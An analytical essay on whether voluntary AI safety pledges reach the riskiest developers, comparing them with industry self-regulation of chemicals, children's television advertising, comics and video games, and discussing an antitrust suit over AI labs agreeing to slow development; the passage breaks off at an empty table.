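# Do voluntary AI safety commitments reach the developers who most need them?

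## How a voluntary pledge can miss the riskiest firms

A voluntary commitment is a firm's public promise to take safety measures, with no legal penalty for refusing to make it. Since 2023, governments and industry bodies have asked AI developers for many such promises, including to test models for dangerous abilities before release, publish safety policies, and stop their products from making certain kinds of images. Broadcasters, comics publishers, game makers, websites and food companies made comparable promises about children years or decades earlier, often while facing possible legislation. In both fields, the question is whether the promises reach the firms whose conduct most needs to change.

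A voluntary commitment usually comes with a list of signatories, as at Seoul in 2024 and with the Paris Call of 2026. The number of signatories does not show whether the commitment reaches the developers who most need it, because firms differ enormously in how much harm they could do. They also differ in what they would have done without signing, and some sign without changing what they do.

### Four failures

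A commitment can go wrong in four ways, and each calls for different evidence.

- Risky firms stay out. The promise costs a careful firm little, because it already does most of what the text asks, while a firm that would have to change refuses. Economists call this advantageous selection. The advantage is to the scheme, whose members look good on average; the public may gain nothing.
- Risky firms join for cover. A firm with a poor record has the most to gain from a scheme's good name, so it signs up to borrow it. This is adverse selection.
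- Signatories do not do what they promised, which is non-compliance.
- The terms weaken later. The signatories, or the body that runs the scheme, rewrite the promise, and a firm can then comply fully with a text that no longer asks for much.

Strict terms and inspections deal with non-compliance, but they also give a risky firm a reason to stay away. *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash's study of voluntary schemes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes this as a tension in all such clubs, because the public benefit depends both on how many firms join and on how much the club demands of them.

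### Which firms "most need" a commitment

In AI, "the riskiest firms" can mean at least three things. It can mean frontier developers, whose models are at or near the highest current level of ability and might therefore do damage that weaker models could not. It can mean the least careful developers, of any size, who release models after little testing. Or it can mean the developers whose products people misuse most.

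The developers with the strongest models, those with the fewest safety staff and those whose models are most useful to criminals overlap only in part. A frontier developer may employ a large safety staff. An app that turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes needs no frontier model, and its maker may have no safety staff at all. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back, so it can be useful to criminals even if it lags well behind the frontier. Every frontier developer could therefore sign a commitment to test the strongest models for help with weapons without any effect on image abuse. Whether a commitment reaches the riskiest developers depends on which harm it is meant to prevent.

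### Reach and added effect

A little arithmetic keeps these things apart. For each firm *i* in an industry, let

- *hᵢ* be the harm to expect from it if it took no precautions,
- *jᵢ* be 1 if it joins and 0 if it does not,
- *bᵢ* be the share of that harm it would prevent anyway,
- *cᵢ* be the share it prevents as a member.

Two quantities follow:

Reach = Σ *jᵢhᵢ* ÷ Σ *hᵢ*

Added effect = Σ *jᵢhᵢ*(*cᵢ* − *bᵢ*)

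Reach is the share of the industry's total hazard that comes from signatories. The added effect is the harm the commitment prevents beyond what signatories would have prevented anyway. High capability or heavy misuse raises *h*, though for different harms, and carelessness lowers *b*.

In an invented industry of ten firms, eight are careful (*h* = 1 each) and two are risky (*h* = 16 each), so the total hazard is 40. If the eight careful firms sign, the organisers can announce that 80% of the industry has signed, but the signatories hold only 8 of the 40 units of hazard. They would have prevented 60% of their own hazard anyway (*b* = 0.6) and prevent 70% as members (*c* = 0.7), so the pledge prevents 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 units, or 2% of the total. If only one risky firm signs, and the pledge raises the share of its own hazard that it prevents by 0.3, that prevents 16 × 0.3 = 4.8 units, or 12%.

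| Who signs | Share of firms | Reach | Added effect | As share of total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight careful firms, *c* − *b* = 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0.8 | 2% |
| One risky firm, *c* − *b* = 0.3 | 10% | 40% | 4.8 | 12% |
| Both risky firms, conduct unchanged | 20% | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| All ten, with the gains above | 100% | 100% | 10.4 | 26% |

The row in which both risky firms sign and change nothing represents joining for cover, and it shows that reach alone is not enough either. Adverse selection raises reach but threatens *c* − *b*, which can even turn negative if a firm becomes less careful once it benefits from the scheme's reputation. A risky firm that slipped by only five percentage points would add 0.8 units of harm and cancel everything the eight careful firms had achieved. Non-compliance keeps *c* close to *b* from the start, while a later weakening of the terms lets *c* fall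 back after an initial improvement.

Nobody can measure *h* for the gravest AI risks, and the 16 here is made up. But the ordering would hold even with a good deal of error, because with these numbers one risky firm has to improve by only five points to match all eight careful ones. A more serious problem is that the formula counts only changes inside the signatory firms, so it leaves out any effect a commitment has on firms that never signed. Some evidence from the chemical industry suggests that such effects occur.

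### Who joined the chemical industry's programme

The best-studied case of firms joining a voluntary programme to shield themselves from criticism is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created in October 1989. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes specified the procedures firms had to have but set no pollution targets.

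King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), examined which firms belonged to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, and how their emissions changed afterward. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, taken from the Toxics Release Inventory, a register of emissions that American factories must report to the EPA. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average across its plants, weighted by their size.

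In 1990, firms were more likely to be in the programme if they polluted more than expected for their size and sector, or if their sector was more polluting. Members also tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. The 130 members made up about 9% of the firms but, because they were large, owned roughly a third of the plants. The programme's coverage therefore looked lower when measured by firms than by plants, the reverse of the invented example above.

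King and Lenox think two motives explain the pattern. A company such as Du Pont depends so much on the industry's reputation that it will pay to improve it even if other firms do little. A heavy polluter wants protection, because after an accident or in a lawsuit it can cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice.

Firms that already belonged to the association in 1989 got the programme along with their membership, so the 1990 figures partly reflect who had joined a lobby group earlier for other reasons, rather than who chose the programme. The firms that entered between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, since they knew what they were joining. They too were dirtier than the firms that stayed out, but by a smaller margin. King and Lenox also conceded that members might have reported their emissions more scrupulously, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

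King and Lenox found no sign that the programme helped. Members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When the researchers compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That stricter test is weak because it uses only the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that membership made firms worse, but more confident that it had not improved them.

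Compared with 1987 to 1989, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while the rate among members rose by less than two. One explanation King and Lenox offered is that the programme did more to reduce emissions among non-members than among members, perhaps by drawing public attention to firms that hadn't joined.

They blamed the disappointing record on the lack of penalties. Members graded their own progress each year, no outsider had to check the grades, and the association had expelled no member for falling short. The industry replied, in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a modernised management system had since replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification.

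### Four associations, with and without expulsion

If a lack of penalties lets polluting firms join, a scheme with penalties should attract fewer of them. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash tested this in a 2003 comparison of four trade association programmes, and Lenox outlined the result in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003). The sample covered more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. In at least one programme the more polluting firms tended to join, and in another the cleaner ones did. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that did not comply, while the less successful ones had none.

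*Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash's survey of American trade codes, describes how the National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members buy from the big manufacturers and resell, disciplined companies. It suspended several that missed its first reporting deadline in 1992. It ended three memberships in 1995, when firms would not take part in an outside review of their written policies, and nine more after a 1998 vote to require on-site audits. The manufacturers' association said it had never expelled anyone, although some firms reportedly resigned under pressure to improve.

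The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. Responsible Care required the manufacturers to check on the firms that handled their products, and a distributor that failed the check could lose its supplier. Many distributors preferred one common audit to a separate inspection by every company they bought from.

*Postcards from the Edge*, Berchicci and King's 2007 review of research on business and the environment, treated the four-programme comparison as empirical confirmation that sanctions work. Lenox himself offered expulsion only as a likely explanation, which seems the safer reading. The sample is small, and the four programmes differed in industry, customers and purpose as well as in discipline. The cause could also run backwards, since an association of clean firms will find it easier to vote for expulsion. Other research does tend to support the view that sanctions matter.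 Berchicci and King cited a hotel eco-label in Costa Rica and an environmental charter for American ski resorts, both weakly enforced. The hotels in the scheme performed no better than others, and the resorts in the charter performed worse. Benjamin Edelman found adverse selection among websites that displayed privacy seals. The nuclear power industry's self-policing body, by contrast, had the backing of a federal regulator and a much better reputation.

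So a voluntary scheme can attract either safer or riskier firms, and its rules probably help to decide which. Expelling the worst members stops them from using membership as cover and improves the scheme's reputation, but it also means the scheme no longer reaches them. The distributors that lost their membership could still sell chemicals. Whether expulsion is worthwhile depends on what happens to the firm afterwards. It is a real penalty if suppliers drop the firm or a regulator steps in. If nothing happens, the scheme is left covering only careful firms.

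### Why comparing members with outsiders misleads

If the members of a voluntary scheme are safer than the firms outside it, the scheme may have made them safer, or they may have joined because they were already safe. Likewise, if the members are more dangerous, that does not necessarily mean the scheme did harm. The scheme's added effect depends on *b*, what a member would have done had it not joined. Researchers cannot observe *b*, so they have to use a proxy for it.

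Comparing changes in firms' performance instead of levels helps, but not enough. King and Lenox found that firms with bad scores in one year tended to improve faster in the next. This happens partly by chance, since a plant that had a spill last year probably will not have one this year, and partly because dirty plants still have cheap improvements to make. A scheme can therefore look effective while doing nothing if it attracts dirty firms, or look useless if it attracts clean ones that have little left to fix.

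Giving firms credit for past work causes a similar problem. In the EPA's 33/50 programme, firms pledged to cut their emissions of 17 chemicals by a third and then by half. An early study found that participants cut toxic emissions by more than other firms, but later studies by the economists Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna found little difference. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) reports that Vidovic and Khanna attributed their result mainly to a rule that let participants count reductions from before the programme began, which in the formula means that firms counted *b* as *c*.

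Griffiths and colleagues, economists at the EPA, tried to do better in a study of Ohio's Tox-Minus scheme. In September 2007 the state invited 100 of its largest emitters to set a five-year reduction goal. Forty-four accepted, and nine uninvited plants also joined. The economists estimated each plant's likelihood of joining from its characteristics before the scheme, matched every participant with a non-participant that had been about as likely to join, and compared how emissions changed in the two groups. Matching accounts only for differences recorded in the data, so it would miss a plant manager's private resolve to clean up, which might prompt both the signature and the improvement.

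Plants that were invited to join made significant cuts in their air emissions whether or not they joined, perhaps because a letter from the regulator was warning enough. Comparing the plants that accepted with those that declined would have missed this effect, because both groups made cuts. Joining did seem to lead to further cuts in pollutants that the federal Clean Air Act already covered, which participants reduced more than non-participants did. All 53 participants sent in their first promised progress report, but only 42 sent in the next.

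Researchers can also study what happens when a scheme tightens its own rules, because its membership stays much the same. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 chemical plants, inside and outside the programme, from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically significant average effect of certification on accidents, but accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The inspectors may also have checked the wrong thing. Nash noted that the programme's earlier, optional reviews checked whether a firm had a procedure on paper, such as a plan for a transport accident, and not whether the procedure worked.

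All of these studies rely on data that the firms did not volunteer. American law already required chemical plants to report their emissions before Responsible Care existed, whether or not they belonged to any program. King and Lenox wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers filed no comparable firm-by-firm reports of harm before the first commitments of 2023, so their *b* must largely be inferred.

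## Television advertising to children: the broadcasters' code and the advertising industry's monitor

Two American schemes have tried to restrain advertising to children without a legal penalty for staying out. Broadcasters wrote the first, the Television Code, and each station decided whether to subscribe. The advertising industry runs the second, the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), which monitors advertisers whether or not they have signed up. Congress later wrote limits much like the code's into law, so the television industry has been subject first to voluntary limits and then to legal ones.

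### The Television Code

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), whose members included the three big commercial networks and more than 500 stations, ran the code from 1952. Any commercial station could subscribe, member or not, and subscribers could display a seal of good practice. In 1978 over 65% of commercial stations subscribed, and they accounted for an estimated 85% of television viewing. Much of what is known about how the code worked comes from the lawsuit that ended its advertising limits, particularly Judge Harold Greene's opinion in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982).

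For most programmes outside prime time, the code let a network's affiliated stations run 16 minutes of commercials an hour. Children's programmes had stricter limits. *Children's Television Act of 1990*, a law journal article on the later legislation, lists the 1974 voluntary limits as 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 9.5 at weekends.

NAB's Code Authority, which had an annual budget of about $770,000, checked subscribers by reading their programme logs for one or two randomly chosen five-day periods a year. The only formal penalty was losing the seal, which could happen after a formal hearing if a station broke the rules continually, wilfully or grossly. A code official testified that the threat alone made stations comply, because none wanted a reputation for defying the system. Some advertisers also told NAB in a 1965 survey that they preferred stations that subscribed.

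The networks gave the code more force than the seal did. NAB told another regulator that national advertisers could get commercials onto the networks only if the commercials complied with the code. The networks were gatekeepers, businesses that others depend on to reach customers, so the code also bound toy and cereal makers that had never signed it.

Measured by viewing, the code covered more of the industry than its share of stations suggests, as was the case with Responsible Care in chemicals. The 85% share of viewing may still overstate the code's reach, because the hazard depends on how much advertising each station ran as well as how many people watched. If stations outside the code had run twice as many commercials an hour as subscribers, they would have carried about 26% of the advertising that viewers saw. NAB maintained that many of these stations followed the code anyway.

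### One promise kept and one broken

In 1970 the campaign group Action for Children's Television petitioned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, to require a minimum amount of children's programming each week. The FCC later wrote in the Federal Register (1980) that in 1974 it had decided to set out policies and let the industry carry them out. The industry's assurance that it could meet the guidelines by regulating itself was a major influence on that decision.

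In its guidelines, the FCC expected stations to keep to the code's time limits on advertising, separate programmes clearly from commercials, and stop using a programme's host or characters to sell products. It also expected them to show more children's programmes overall, including more educational ones, some made for particular age groups, and more on weekdays. Stations had until January 1976 to comply fully.

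In 1979 an FCC task force reported that broadcasters had generally complied with the advertising guidelines but not with the programming ones. It had compared the 1973–74 season with that of 1977–78:

| Commercial stations | 1973–74 | 1977–78 |
|---|---|---|
| Children's programmes, hours a week per station | 10.5 | 11.3 |
| The same, network affiliates only | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| The same, independent stations only | 10.6 | 14.3 |
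| Educational programmes from the networks, hours per station | 2.77 | 2.76 |
| Educational programmes from syndicators, hours per station | 1.42 | 1.14 |
| Share of children's programmes shown at weekends | 53.7% | 47.3% |

The independent stations account for the whole increase in hours, and their reasons may have been commercial. In a city with many channels, a small station can do better by serving children than by competing for a share of the general audience. Nearly half of all children's programmes still aired at weekends, when children did only 8% of their viewing.

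An NAB lawyer called the task force's report misleading because it left out the large amount of children's programming on public television and gave no credit for improvements in quality, according to TV Digest (1979), a trade newsletter. The task force had indeed not tried to judge quality, but public television's output has little bearing on whether commercial stations did what the FCC had asked.

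The task force attributed the programming failure to money. Children influence few purchases, so advertisers pay less to reach them than to reach adults, and a programme for four-year-olds draws only part of an already small audience. Money may also explain why stations kept their promise on advertising. A station that cuts commercials on its own loses income, but if nearly all stations cut them, advertising time becomes scarce and its price rises. NAB's own lawyer conceded in court that the code had some effect on prices, though he added that everything does. Keeping the advertising promise may therefore have cost stations little, or even made them money, whereas keeping the programming promise would have meant giving up airtime they could sell for more.

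### The antitrust case

The Justice Department had sued NAB in June 1979, a few months before the task force reported. It argued that stations competing for advertisers had illegally agreed to restrict what they sold, and it later set out its reasons in a *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982). The suit challenged the code's limits on advertising minutes per hour and on the number of interruptions, as well as a rule against advertising two products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds. Senator Daniel Inouye told an NAB conference in November 1979 that the suit was wrong because it would lead to many more commercials.

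In March 1982 Greene struck down the two-product rule without a trial. The rule made a company with two products to promote buy a full minute even if it wanted only 30 seconds, and on a popular network programme the difference could exceed $100,000. He sent the other limits to trial because he thought stations might have carried no more advertising even without the code, since frequencies are limited and a station must serve the public interest to keep its licence.

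NAB first argued that nobody had to join and that nothing happened to those who broke the rules. Greene rejected this defence, citing the log checks, the disciplinary procedure and the officials' statements that the threat of suspension worked. He suggested in a footnote that a court might be more lenient towards purely advisory standards, which nobody promises to follow and nobody enforces. The sanctions that help a trade association's voluntary scheme work therefore become evidence, in an antitrust case, that competitors have made a binding agreement.

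NAB also argued that limits on advertising served the public. In response, Greene followed a 1978 Supreme Court decision about a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society had defended the ban by warning that price competition would lead to cost-cutting and poor workmanship. The Supreme Court held that these consequences were irrelevant even if real, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Greene wrote that, by the same logic, it would not matter if NAB were right about the public interest.

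The trial never took place, because in July 1982 NAB agreed to drop all the challenged rules and the government agreed not to oppose an order cancelling the March ruling. Action for Children's Television asked the court to spare the limits for children's programmes. In his second opinion, *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters* (1982), Greene expressed sympathy with the aim but refused the request. He wrote that any exemption had to come from Congress, as it had for insurance and baseball. For ten years NAB could not adopt, enforce or suggest a limit on the quantity of television advertising. Each station remained free to set its own limit, and the stations could still lobby together for a law or regulation.

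Because of the settlement, nobody had to produce the best evidence of the code's added effect either, which was the comparison Greene had proposed of how much advertising subscribers and non-subscribers carried. A large gap could have meant that the code restrained subscribers, or that stations with less advertising were more likely to sign. If the two groups had carried the same amount, either the code had little effect or, as NAB claimed, non-subscribers were following it too.

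### The same limits as law

The FCC removed its own limits on advertising time in 1984. *Children's Television Act* (2011), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), records that advertising in children's programmes increased during the 1980s while educational programming declined. That suggests the earlier limits had restrained at least some stations. But the code and the FCC's limits disappeared within two years of each other, so it is unclear from the increase how much of the restraint came from the code.

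Congress responded with the Children's Television Act of 1990, which limits advertising in programmes for children aged 12 and under to 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 10.5 at weekends. The weekday limit is the same as the voluntary code's, and the weekend limit is a minute higher. But the law covers more broadcasters than the code did, because it applies to every commercial station and to cable operators, and the FCC extended the limits to satellite services.

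Stations report their own violations when they renew their licences. According to GAO, more than 600 stations reported about 7,000 violations in the two rounds of renewals that began in 1996 and 2004, and 5,332 of these were overruns of the time limits. The United States had 3,349 licensed commercial stations in 1998, so roughly one in six reported at least one violation over the two rounds. Penalties totalled almost $3 million, or a little over $400 per violation, and many stations received only a written reprimand.

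The FCC also ran its own checks between 2000 and 2004. Each year it watched two to four hours of children's programmes on each of about 25 stations. Over the five years it found one violation by a station in 250 to 500 hours of television. It then stopped the checks because it thought its staff had more urgent work.

No comparable rate exists for the voluntary years. The task force found only that stations had generally complied, and it measured the whole industry, including stations that had never subscribed to the code. Most stations seem to have kept to the limits most of the time under both systems, which gives little support to the idea that broadcasters ignored the limits until they became law.

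Cable television is a better test of what a legal limit achieves by itself. Cable operators had to obey the same limits as stations but did not renew a licence in the same way, and FCC officials told GAO that none had ever reported a violation. When the FCC included cable in its checks in 2003, it found that one network had exceeded the time limits 591 times, with more than 1,000 extra 30-second commercials. A second network had broken the rules on content 31 times in about a year. The two networks reached over 85 million households. Their payments to the Treasury were formally voluntary, because the law held the cable operators responsible, not the networks that supplied the programmes.

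So the stations' thousands of self-reported violations do not mean that they behaved worse than cable operators, because a station that hid a violation risked a larger penalty and eventually its licence, while a cable operator risked very little. Without inspection or a duty to report, even a mandatory rule can produce a spotless record that is almost no evidence of compliance. Next TV's *FCC Revives Commercial Ad Limit Audits for Cable, Satellite* reported that, after GAO's criticism, the FCC said it already had a plan to resume auditing cable and satellite services.

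When the FCC does act, it can be strict. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2010), it proposed seven fines in 2010 of $25,000 to $70,000 per station, many of them for overruns of 15 seconds. In one case, a commercial for a Nintendo Game Boy, shown during a Pokémon programme, displayed part of a Pokémon card for one second. The FCC treated the whole programme as a commercial, which put it far over the hourly limit.

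The Federal Communications Commission applied the same rule on a larger scale in September 2024. *Children's Programming Commercial Limits Violations Result in $3M Fine for Broadcasters* (2024) reports that the commission fined the licensees of more than 100 stations a total of $3,334,000. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explained that Sinclair Broadcast Group and 18 other broadcasters had shown commercials for Hot Wheels toys during a programme called *Team Hot Wheels*. The fines in that single order exceeded all the penalties from the two earlier rounds of renewals combined.

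### A monitor that nobody has to join

GAO came across one breach that the FCC had missed. In 2006 a self-regulatory body in the advertising industry noticed that a commercial aired during a programme showed a DVD of that programme. The network admitted the mistake, but a senior FCC official told GAO that he had never heard of it.

The Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) monitors firms whether or not they have signed up, so a careless firm cannot escape attention by declining to sign. The advertising industry founded it in 1974, the year the FCC chose to rely on the broadcasters' code. CARU examines advertising, websites and apps aimed at children, and checks them against its own guidelines and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. It also certifies apps under that Act and has a sister scheme for food advertisers, but firms choose whether to join those programmes.

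The case of Musical.ly, an app for making and sharing short lip-sync videos that later became part of TikTok, went through every stage. CARU found the app through routine monitoring, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *CARU Refers Social Network App Musical.ly to FTC*. The app had an age screen meant to stop children under 13 from registering, and CARU opened a review of how the app dealt with these children. CARU ends a review by recommending changes, which a firm can refuse. Musical.ly said it would not comply with the recommendations on children's privacy. On 24 April 2018 CARU (2018) announced that it had referred the company to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the privacy law.

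Ten months later the company agreed to pay $5.7 million to settle charges that it had collected children's personal information without their parents' consent. Loeb & Loeb (2019), another law firm, called the payment a record. To register, users had to give a name, an email address, a phone number, a short biography and a photograph. Accounts were public unless the user changed the setting, and strangers could send direct messages even to users with private accounts. All five FTC commissioners voted for the settlement, and the FTC (2019) thanked CARU for helping bring the matter to its attention.

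Unlike the expelled chemical distributors, Musical.ly had never joined a voluntary program, but its refusal still brought it before a regulator. CARU itself could only recommend changes. The payment depended on an existing privacy law and an agency willing to enforce it. Without them, Musical.ly could have ignored the recommendations with little consequence.

The monitoring also came late. People had been downloading Musical.ly since 2014, and by the time of the settlement the app had 65 million registered US accounts, so the payment came to about nine cents per account. We cannot tell from one successful referral how many firms CARU never notices, or how many accept its recommendations and then do not carry them out.

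In May 2024 CARU extended the same approach to artificial intelligence, warning companies that its advertising and privacy guidelines also apply when they use generative AI in products and advertisements for children. The warning concerns how firms sell to children and handle their data. Testing models for dangerous abilities is outside CARU's remit, and the FTC's privacy powers would be of little use against a developer that refused to test.

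### The antitrust problem for AI developers

AI companies now face the legal objection that ended the broadcasters' limits. On 18 September 2026, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California and asked to represent subscribers across the country. Their central claim is that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of what subscribers pay for (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

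The alleged agreement was made largely in public. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down in favour of stronger safety measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed agreement the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several leading laboratories acknowledged the competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

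That pressure is the strongest argument for acting together. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to less careful rivals, just as a station that cut its commercials alone would have lost income. The plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down jointly, but not to a company deciding to do so by itself. Their lawyer argues that private agreements among profit-making companies are a dangerous way to control AI safety.

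The NAB case is a weaker precedent against the AI companies than it might seem. Greene never decided whether the limits on advertising time were illegal, and the settlement provided for cancelling the one ruling he made. NAB also had a written code, log checks and a disciplinary procedure, whereas the AI companies' leaders made public statements, which a court may not accept as an agreement. The Supreme Court's decision about the engineers is a greater problem for the companies. If a court finds an agreement to restrict output, they cannot defend it simply by showing that competition is unsafe.

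Some safety commitments carry more legal risk than others. An agreement to slow development limits what companies sell by design, while a promise to test models before release or share warnings about security flaws need not. This could push companies towards legally safer commitments and away from the costliest ones, even where the costliest would prevent more harm.

Amodei had anticipated the difficulty. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between laboratories, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman thought safety work need not wait for a waiver. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the question for its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

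Guidance might reassure companies that the government will not sue them, but it would not necessarily stop their customers from suing. In the NAB case, Greene held that only Congress can grant immunity, either directly or by giving an agency authority over the conduct, and that supportive statements from the FCC and congressional committees did not grant it. The companies can still ask for legislation together, as the broadcasters could after 1982, and the plaintiffs do not object to that, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). For children's television, the Act came eight years after the settlement.

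## Comic books and video games: age ratings enforced by shops and distributors

In 1948, some comics publishers adopted a code against torture scenes, sympathetic criminals and foul language. No one could impose it on the other publishers, as the television networks could impose the broadcasters' code on toy makers that had never signed it. CBLDF, the comics trade's legal defence fund, blames the 1948 code's failure on patchy participation and a lack of standards for reviewing comics. When the publishers tried again in 1954, the wholesalers who delivered comics to newsstands backed them.

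### The Comics Code of 1954

In the spring of 1954, a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings on comic books. William Gaines, whose company EC Comics published well-known horror titles, called other publishers together to organise a defence. Nine came, and they voted first to ban the words "crime", "horror" and "terror" from titles. The ban would have ended his best-selling comics, and Gaines walked out.

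According to *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* (2013), a history of the campaign against comics, the others announced the Comics Magazine Association of America in September. The association hired Charles Murphy, a New York magistrate, to administer a code of 41 provisions. Murphy and five reviewers read each comic before publication, asked for changes, and later compared the printed issue with the pages they had approved. Comics that passed carried a seal on the cover.

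By December, 28 of the 31 publishers had joined. The three that stayed out were EC; Gilberton, which published *Classics Illustrated* and denied that its products were comic books; and Dell, the industry's sales leader. Dell's publisher, George Delacorte, complained that the association would only regulate objectionable comics rather than eliminate them, and he refused to ally Dell with publishers of inferior comics.

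The association claimed to represent 90% of the industry's output, which is hard to believe because Dell was not a member. Dell sold 435 million comics in 1953, or about 36 million a month, and the trade press put the whole industry's peak that year at about 90 million a month. Circulation figures from the period are rough, but the members' share of sales was probably nearer 60%. Dell's absence may not have mattered much for the code's reach, since it was the biggest firm outside the scheme but also one of the most careful. Even the association's president, John Goldwater, called its comics wholesome.

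Goldwater also said that distributors would not block comics without the seal, because doing so might be illegal. But according to Amy Kiste Nyberg, a historian of the code, wholesalers in practice handled only approved comics, except for those from Dell and *Classics Illustrated*. Dell was probably exempt because of its size and reputation. A wholesaler that dropped Dell would have lost about two-fifths of its comics sales, and the code's own sponsors praised Dell's titles. Some people still took the missing seal as a sign that Dell's comics were bad, so from March 1955 Dell printed a pledge to parents that its name guaranteed clean entertainment.

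EC had no such bargaining power. In September 1954 Gaines cancelled his horror and crime comics and announced a "clean" line, a change he said would cost $250,000 a year. Distributors still refused to carry EC without the seal, so around the end of the year, about four months after publicly refusing to join, he gave in. He said that otherwise he would have had to close his offices. But EC's comics remained almost impossible to sell even with the seal, and after ten months of quarrels with Murphy, Gaines resigned and gave up comic books. He kept *Mad*, which was outside the code because it was a magazine.

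It is less clear how much the code improved what children read. A citizens' committee in Cincinnati rated comics every year and found something objectionable in 59% of them in 1954, 63% in 1955 and 43% in 1956. In 1956, it objected to 105 of the 203 comics with the seal (52%) but only 10 of the 65 without it (15%). The unsealed comics that could still reach newsstands probably came mostly from Dell and Gilberton, so this comparison mainly reflects which publishers had stayed out of the code. The fall in the overall share of objectionable comics between 1955 and 1956 is better evidence that the code worked, although the committee may have grown more lenient, and the market was shrinking fast. Monthly sales had dropped to about 40 million by the end of 1955.

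The reviewers also missed advertisements in 47 comics for a catalogue from which children could order knives and whips. Murphy had to cancel the advertisements in early 1955. The code did not stop states from legislating either. By July 1955, 13 states had banned crime, horror or sex comics or restricted their sale.

### What the code suppressed

The code went far beyond crime and horror. By December 1954 the reviewers had rejected 126 stories and made publishers replace 5,656 panels, most often because of how women were drawn. The rules required respect for government and parents, and the reviewers even removed slang. Nyberg writes that they gave the seal only to comics suitable for the youngest readers, although comics can also tell stories for adults.

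Gaines said that Murphy's office rejected one EC story because it showed a Black astronaut with sweat on his face, which the office said broke the code's ban on ridiculing any race or religion. Nyberg records two other versions of the dispute. She also writes that several other publishers closed in the 1950s partly because of the code, and partly because of television and distribution problems.

Much of this material was lawful. Publishers could challenge a government censor in court under the First Amendment, but they had little legal recourse against wholesalers who declined to carry their comics. The wholesalers' refusal made the code effective against EC and also shut out publishers who wanted to make comics for adults.

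That lasted until specialist distributors began taking orders from comic shops and supplying them directly. Neither the distributors nor the shops insisted on the seal. New publishers used this route to sell comics for adults, and even members of the association created separate imprints for it to avoid the review. Marvel left in 2001 and set up its own ratings. DC and Archie, the last two publishers to print the seal, dropped it in 2011.

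### How American video games get their ratings

The games industry's American trade association set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), whose ratings run from "Everyone" to "Mature" (M, for players aged 17 and over) and "Adults Only". *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) describes how the board rates a boxed game. The publisher fills in a questionnaire about the content and sends a video of the relevant scenes, and at least three trained raters recommend a rating. Testers may play the game after release to check for undisclosed content, and a publisher that conceals content faces fines of up to $1 million. The European equivalent, Pan-European Game Information (PEGI), reviews the game itself instead of a video and can fine a publisher up to €500,000.

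Publishers pay for their ratings, so the raters' income comes from the firms they judge. Publishers do not have to apply for a rating, but the big console makers generally refuse unrated games and most large American retail chains will not stock them. A publisher that did not get its games rated would therefore lose most of its market, as EC Comics did.

The shops have a second job, which is to refuse M-rated games to children. No federal law requires this.

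### Sending teenagers into the shops

After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, the FTC began testing whether shops and cinemas enforced the industries' ratings. It sent 13- to 16-year-olds in without a parent to try to buy M-rated games, tickets and DVDs for R-rated films, and CDs with a parental advisory label. In 2003 they visited 899 cinemas and shops in 39 states, according to the FTC. In later rounds, the number of visits to each chain reflected its market share. In the winter of 2010–11, the teenagers tried to buy games 278 times and each of the other products about as often.

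In the FTC's first survey, in 2000, 84% of underage shoppers managed to buy an M-rated game, according to the Entertainment Merchants Association's *FTC Survey*. Techdirt's *If Your Kid's Playing M-Rated Games, You Can't Blame The Retailer* (2013) gives 85%. The share had halved to 42% by 2006 and halved again by 2008, as the FTC (2008) reported. Most of the later figures come from FTC releases in 2011 and 2013.

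| Share of teenagers able to buy | 2008 | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
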